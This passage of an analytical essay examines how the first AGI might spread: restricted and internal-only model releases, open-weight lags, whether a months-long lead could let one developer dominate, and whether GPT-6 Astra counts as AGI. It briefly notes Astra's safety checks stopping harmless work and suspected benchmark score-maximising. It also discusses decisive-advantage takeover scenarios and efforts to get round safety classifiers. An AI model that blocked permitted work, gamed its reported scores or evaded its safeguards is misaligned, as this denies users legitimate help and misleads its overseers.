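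These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's stages well. People adopted the chatbots quickly, firms adopted them more slowly, and the benefits that depend on reorganised work are still small. The results are a much weaker test of the new-employee argument, because it assumes an AI that can learn a job over months, which current models cannot do. If an AGI could do that and also handle the testing, review and planning, the other 64% of the work in the example would speed up too.

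The first AGI would also start partway up the adoption curve. By the time it arrived, many firms would already have contracts with AI companies, staff who were used to AI, and software that gave a model access to their files. They might adopt the AGI just by accepting an update, much as 4G spread quickly in places that already had mobile phones. At first, most would probably use it for the same work as the previous model.

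## Who would get access, and when

Firms can accept an update only if the developer offers it to them at a price they can afford. With most past technologies, price was the main obstacle. A few people who were rich or had a special use for the technology bought the expensive first version, and others bought it as it became cheaper.

The mobile phone followed this sequence closely. In 1983 Motorola priced the DynaTAC 8000X, the first hand-held mobile phone sold, at $3,995, or about $13,000 in today's money. It weighed about 800 grams, took ten hours to charge and allowed roughly half an hour of conversation. Early customers were mostly businesspeople, many of whom had car phones. The American mobile operators' trade association counted about 340,000 subscriptions at the end of 1985 and nearly 34 million ten years later, when phones and calls cost far less.

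Falling prices would widen access to AGI in the same way, but probably faster. If the cost fell fivefold each year, customers who would pay $30 an hour for routine office work would wait only about two years longer than those who would pay $1,000 an hour for help with drug design or a large lawsuit. But AI developers don't have to sell their best model to everyone who can pay for it, and in 2026 they often didn't.

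### The developer's own staff

Unlike a phone maker, which gains little by keeping its best handset for its own employees, an AI developer can use an unreleased model for research, including research on its successor, and pays only for the computing time.

For example, in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating the model. It later published ten more results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

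By September OpenAI had an internal model stronger than the one it was about to sell. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The internal model had recently shown a "step change" in performance, so the staff tried it on all the problems still open.

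About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes it as a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down after a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer can check. Selected customers first got Astra that same week, when OpenAI's staff were already using a better system for the harder work.

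Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems using the commercially available versions of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Comparing their year with OpenAI's 88 hours exaggerates the internal model's advantage because, by Buckmaster's account, OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about their work and used a similar approach.

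Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Whatever happened in this case, anyone who rents a model from a company that has a better one has reason to ask the same question.

OpenAI gave the internal model about 4,000 problems and released 722 resulting manuscripts on 6 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes proof had reportedly needed millions of dollars' worth of computation, but nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt. Many mathematicians could have afforded that, but OpenAI was not selling access to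 the model. It had offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which did not include this one.

OpenAI therefore had the model to itself for at least five weeks, and it isn't the only company to work this way. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions an unreleased research version of Claude. The first AGI would probably also be available only to its developer's staff for a while. Five weeks would matter little if AI kept improving at its present pace, but much more if the staff were using the AGI to build a better one.

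### Approved customers only

Developers also sell some models only to customers they have vetted. Fortune (2026) first reported the existence of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March, after a data leak, and Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April (Claude Fast, *Claude Mythos Preview*). Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses in software.

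The company instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Organisations that were not selected could not get access by offering to pay more. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover usage.

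On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. The versions differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request to Fable 5, and if they detect one that involves cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Both versions cost $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, under half of what Mythos Preview had cost.

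The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of what Mythos Preview could do, but in November people still could not buy the hacking skills. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the public version, launched on 9 November, blocks most cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggests that the safeguards reduce performance only slightly in other fields. On a test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%.

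Google restricted its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, much more briefly. It announced the model on 30 September for members of its Fairwind Program only. Two weeks later it opened the model to paying customers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders it admits. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that they may not resell or share their access. Vetted defenders get a version with special cybersecurity capabilities, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

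| Model | First users | Price per million tokens (input / output) | How long others waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, from 7 April | $25 / $125 | Nine weeks, for a version with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 and successors | Vetted organisations, from 9 June | $10 / $50, later $8 / $40 | Still restricted after five months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI's staff, by 1 September | Not for sale | Still unreleased after five weeks |
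| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners, from 30 September | $2 / $10, doubling after 30 November | Two weeks, for paying customers |

Access still depends on price after a restriction ends. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* lists the two subscriptions that include Argon at $20 and at least $100 a month, and free Gemini users can't use it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers extra for it until it had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

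Safety is probably not the only motive for these restrictions. A model that outsiders can't use is harder for competitors to copy, and calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity. But Anthropic turned away paying customers for nine weeks, and it accepted that Fable 5 would sometimes block harmless requests. It also had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way round them and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial.

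If developers treat AGI as they treated Mythos, most people will first get a version that passes questions on some subjects to a weaker model. That version would be close to full strength at law, accounting or ordinary programming. Only approved organisations would have an AGI that is equally good at breaking into computers or designing viruses.

### How quickly others catch up

A restriction on one company's model matters less once someone else offers a similar model without it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. AISI puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so this lag is roughly how long a developer can keep a dangerous skill from becoming widely available. For Mythos Preview, that would give security teams until sometime between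 early August and early November 2026 to repair the flaws the model could find.

Downloading a model is easier than running it, since the largest ones need a rack of expensive chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. If that held for AGI, a hobbyist could have a version at home within about a year of the first AGI's release, though it might do better on benchmarks than at real work.

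These lags also understate a developer's lead, because they run from the time a model becomes available for testing, and its developer may have been using it for weeks or months before that. If a company used an AGI internally for six months before releasing it, its lead over open-weight developers would be ten months, even if they caught up as quickly after release as they do now. They might well take longer, since outsiders can't copy the answers of a model they have never used.

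The largest companies are much closer to one another. Google announced Argon less than four weeks after OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reports that Argon matched Astra's score on an index of many benchmarks, at 60% of the cost per task.

### Whether a short lead matters

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that such leads were unimportant. He expected AI's ability to come from many separate improvements, most of which any one team would have to get from others. Firms sell their products, staff change employers and ideas leak, so a leader would find it hard to pull far ahead. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services from many suppliers, in which any single powerful system would face others of comparable ability.

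The events of September 2026 fit the part about leaks. A rumour alone prompted OpenAI to start on the Millennium problems, and it had its proof three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough. However, the only thing that leaked quickly was the news that a problem had become solvable. OpenAI could act on that news because it already had a very strong model and plenty of chips, which most others who heard the rumour lacked.

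Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI took off gradually. He started from Christiano's expectation that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage. He put the chance that some project would get such an advantage at 30% or more.

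The size of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving:

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time).

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead means having twice the capability. If it doubles every 12 days, the same lead is ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the capability. A four-week lead like OpenAI's over Google would mean 1.2 times the capability at the slower pace and 5 times at the faster one.

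The calculation assumes that rivals take just as long to catch up when everything else happens ten times as fast. If AI also helped them copy ten times as fast, a four-month lead would shrink to 12 days and again be worth a factor of 2. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Kokotajlo is about whether rivals would catch up faster too. Rivals with an almost equally good AI could probably copy ideas faster, but they could not build data centres in a tenth of the time. They would also learn less if the leader stopped selling its newest models, which it could more easily afford to do if investors were paying for its chips.

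A factor of 1,000 is also less overwhelming than it sounds. It could mean a thousand times as much AI work from the same chips, which would be an enormous advantage in research. But if ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, as Barak believes, a thousandfold gain would improve ability by one and a half times as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The leader would have a much more capable model, but its rivals' models might still be able to understand or resist it.

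A company four months ahead in software would still have to build everything physical, unlike a country thirty years ahead of its enemies, which would already have the ships, guns and factories that go with its knowledge. The company's advantage would be most immediate in cybersecurity, where an attack can be carried out with software alone. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, so an attacker who had it first could have done great damage, though the same lead also gave defenders time to repair the flaws. This is a reason to take short leads seriously in some fields, but it is far from showing that one company could dominate the world.

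### Differences between countries

People in poorer countries have usually waited longer for a new technology and then used it less, but the gap in waiting times has narrowed a great deal. On the trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted to two centuries of data, a technology invented in 1820 took about 39 years to reach Western countries and 88 years to reach the rest. One invented in 1983, their date for the internet, took about 10 years to reach Western countries and 14 to reach the rest.

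Comin and Mestieri find that rich and poor countries have moved apart in how heavily they use technologies, even as their delays in adopting them have converged. In the average country, long-run use relative to the size of the economy was 54% of the Western level. The gap is generally wider for newer technologies. The figure was 83% for mail, but 47% for mobile phones, 38% for the internet and 32% for cars. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.

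AI has reached most countries almost at the same time, but use is already very uneven. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated, largely from usage data from its own software, that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States, so income is not the only influence.

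Microsoft described the gap in AI use between the global North and South as widening because it had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. The relative gap hardly changed, since the share of people using AI in the South stayed at about 57% of the North's. If the odds of use in the South kept growing at their recent rate, the South would reach the North's late-2025 level in about four years. That delay is short compared with electricity's, but the usage figures include anyone who has tried a chatbot. The difference in how much work people do with AI is probably larger.

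AGI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries for a while, because its price would be similar everywhere but wages vary. An AGI at $30 an hour could replace an American office worker, but an employer who pays $3 an hour would have no reason to buy it until its price had fallen tenfold. That would take about 1.4 years if the price fell fivefold a year, and more than four years at the 1.7-fold annual rate of Zhu's price index. Poorer countries could still benefit sooner by using AGI for work they have too few people to do. In a district without a doctor, for example, an AGI could be worth buying even if it cost more than a doctor's local wage.

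Governments may also decide which countries get a capable model. Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 for a time after launching it in June. When the US government allowed the model to return, Anthropic restored access first to a set of American organisations.

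## GPT-6 Astra as a candidate for the first AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. If he is right, Astra's test results, prices and release already show how capable, expensive and widely available the first AGI was.

### Who called it AGI, and who didn't

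At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman said "I think it might be about this model" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) adds that he left readers to decide for themselves. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not officially called the model AGI.

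In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, Brockman says that OpenAI first imagined a point when everyone would agree that a system was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces. He singles out Astra because it can operate a computer much as a person does, an ability he has hoped for since 2015. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

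Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, endorsed the claim on 6 September by posting "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which quotes the exchange, agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

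Forrester, a research and advisory firm, nevertheless decided that Astra is AGI. In August 2025 it had predicted that AGI would arrive in four stages, which it called competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It places Astra in the first stage. Astra builds its own software tools and learns from experience, but it forgets what it learned when the session ends, and it does not collaborate reliably with people. Forrester's first stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a low standard for something called "general", and it seems inconsistent with Forrester's broader definition, under which AGI acts autonomously across domains.

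Other specialists disagreed with Brockman. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose puzzle test Astra earned its most famous score, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh hadn't identified such a task, but his prediction was reasonable given the record of earlier models.

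### Brilliant at mathematics, unreliable at office work

Astra's results vary greatly between tests. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, using figures from the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% |
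| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 40.9% | 30.5% |

These are the best scores at any effort setting (how much reasoning the model does). OpenAI cautions that the models may behave slightly differently in ChatGPT.

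Very few people could come close to Astra's score on FrontierMath. On AutomationBench, it scored 41.4%, failing more than half of the tasks, and no office could leave an assistant with that record unsupervised. This doesn't mean that Astra is worse than a person at such work, because OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. The score depends on how the tester sets up the tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of AutomationBench and got 69% for Astra and 60% for Sol. Astra did better than its predecessor on both versions but still failed often.

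Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. On the version used at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the result as completely flat. By 9 September the firm was using a newer version, on which Astra scored 53, six points above Sol and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models were the same in both versions, so whether Astra counts as an advance on this index depends on which tests it includes. Some older tests leave little room to improve. Sol, for example, had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond.

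Astra did worse than Sol at some ordinary work. Artificial Analysis rates models on tasks from 44 occupations, and Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. By the usual Elo formula, Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. On simulated projects that would take people several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's, which implies that it would win about 63% of comparisons.

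Astra is also more likely than Sol to decline a factual question it can't answer correctly, though it is still far from reliable. Artificial Analysis found that when the models failed to give a correct answer, Sol gave a wrong one 92% of the time and Astra 51%.

These results fit the uneven machine described earlier much better than they fit a machine of average ability at everything.

### Why one test gave both 62.7% and 99.9%

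The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. On 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games. The harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and it accounted for the difference.

A single game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model many requests during the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the only reasoning that carries over from one request to the next is what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of a long session, so the model can build on its earlier work.

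Memory seems to account for most of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter also made Astra cheaper to run, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run on the Standard harness.

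Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol used the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims to have raised the older Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If that result holds up, a model released in July could have scored nearly 100% with good software, and the near-perfect score is weaker evidence that Astra itself was a breakthrough.

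The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because each works under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. So Astra learned these games more efficiently than a typical person, though perhaps not more efficiently than an expert. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But it believes a real AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it points out that their fixed rules and clear goals are much simpler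 than the real world.

The published figures also changed around the launch. Live Science reports that an advance draft gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and that OpenAI briefly halved the published figure for one of Astra's error rates before restoring the original. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until it gives the best score. The ARC score has a more innocent explanation, because ARC Prize's own results include both 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. But reporting only the higher score still shows Astra at its best, which may be better than what a customer usually gets.

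### Dearer than its predecessor, cheaper than an engineer

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, 2.5 times Sol's prices of $4 and $20. Live Science calls this a 250% increase, but it is 150%.

The cost per task rose less than token prices because Astra uses fewer tokens. In Artificial Analysis's first results, Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol, according to Live Science. On the newer index, it cost about 60% more, at $3.26 per task at maximum effort. On coding tasks, where Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, it cost only about 15% more. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra*, which uses another version of the index, gives $6.24 per task at the same token prices. The tests differ, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra became more expensive to use.

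Astra is therefore more expensive than the product it replaced, as the record-breaking models in Gundlach and colleagues' data tended to be. But it cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. The ordinary view also predicts that the first AGI will cost about as much as human labour, or more, and Astra's prices are evidence against this. A coding task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $7.09, which would buy three and a half minutes of a human engineer's time at the $120 an hour used in Ord's comparison. Even if four in ten attempts failed, each success would cost about as much as six minutes of an engineer's time, plus the cost of checking. Most programming tasks worth delegating take a person longer than that.

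People cost much less than Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. For the price of Astra's 99.9% run, it could have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains. Astra can be very cheap at work that suits it and very expensive at learning something unfamiliar. The cost of learning might matter more to an employer who needed Astra to learn a new job by trial and error.

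### A week's wait for paying customers

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised to open it within days to developers and to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. A second OpenAI post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, published the following week, describes it as available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the company's developer service. Subscribers could use it within their existing allowances. Unlike Motorola's first mobile phone, Astra was never a luxury that only a few could afford.

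But customers did not get all of Astra's capabilities. The public version will review code for security flaws and repair them, but it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for Daybreak members. Astra's safety checks can also pause or stop harmless work, which makes it less reliable for unattended use. By the time Astra went on sale, OpenAI's staff had a stronger unreleased model, so Astra may not have been the company's first AGI even if it was the public's. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

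A few months is too short to test whether AGI would take decades to spread through the economy. But OpenAI claims that Astra removes a main cause of delay, because businesses won't have to redesign their workflows or build custom connections before it becomes useful. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman explains that developers have until now had to write a connector for each program an AI uses, and that many programs don't allow one. He says an AI that can operate the screen, mouse and keyboard can use any program a person can.

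This is a version of the argument that AGI would fit into a firm like a new employee. Fitting in this way would remove a technical obstacle, but the AutomationBench score suggests that an AI that can open every program may still fail to finish the job. Brockman himself says that firms still need ways to limit, supervise and track what the AI does. Astra is also off by default on Enterprise plans, so company administrators have to switch it on.

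### Prime numbers and break-ins

The best reason not to call Astra ordinary is that it has done things that hardly any human can do. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and according to OpenAI, Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The model also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood unchanged for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, so mathematicians can check them. Astra's human colleagues may have done much of the work, but an assistant of ordinary ability would not have been much help with either problem.

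Astra's skill at breaking into computers is more alarming. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Axios, the rating means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In expert-led tests with the safeguards off, Astra could take control of hardened web browsers.

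Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built another test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, which suggests that familiarity may explain some of its perfect score. But Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, so Astra's relative advantage was far larger on flaws that neither model was likely to have seen. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Most of these results come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in making Astra look impressive, although a Critical rating obliged it to delay the release and restrict the product.

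Achievements like these don't make Astra superhuman in general. Chess programs have beaten every human for years without being AGI. Astra's strengths are far broader, but they are concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as proving theorems, programming and hacking. Its record is weaker in office work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define.

### Whether Astra counts

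Astra is an AGI under Forrester's definition. It could also be one under the standard of median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks, but nobody has compared it with skilled adults on most of those tasks. According to Diario TI, a review by the AGI Society concluded that the published evidence is insufficient. The review separated the tasks on which evaluators have tested Astra from those for which it found no comparable evidence, because a lack of testing does not show that Astra lacks an ability.

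Astra's AutomationBench score and need for supervision suggest that it doesn't meet the higher bar in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to the standard itself. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An unchanged model could therefore become an AGI, or stop being one, if the labour market changed.

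ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met that standard only in a narrow class of games. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, Astra would also fail any definition that requires every human cognitive ability.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about learning. Forrester faults Astra because its learning ends with the session, and Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that continuous learning might be what AGI means. Brockman answered that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its network or in written notes, as long as it adapts to what people need, and that notes had already taken AI much further than anyone had reason to expect. The ARC-AGI-3 results give him some support, since better memory software alone raised Astra's best score by 37 points. But remembering the rules of a game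 for a few hundred moves is much easier than learning a job over a year, which none of these tests measured.

If Astra is the first AGI, it was erratic, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted, but it was also superhuman at some things, cheap for much of its work and on sale within a week or so. Under a stricter definition, the first AGI would be a later system, which would probably keep Astra's abilities in mathematics and hacking and improve on its weaknesses. Rejecting Astra as an AGI therefore makes it less likely that the first AGI will be ordinary.
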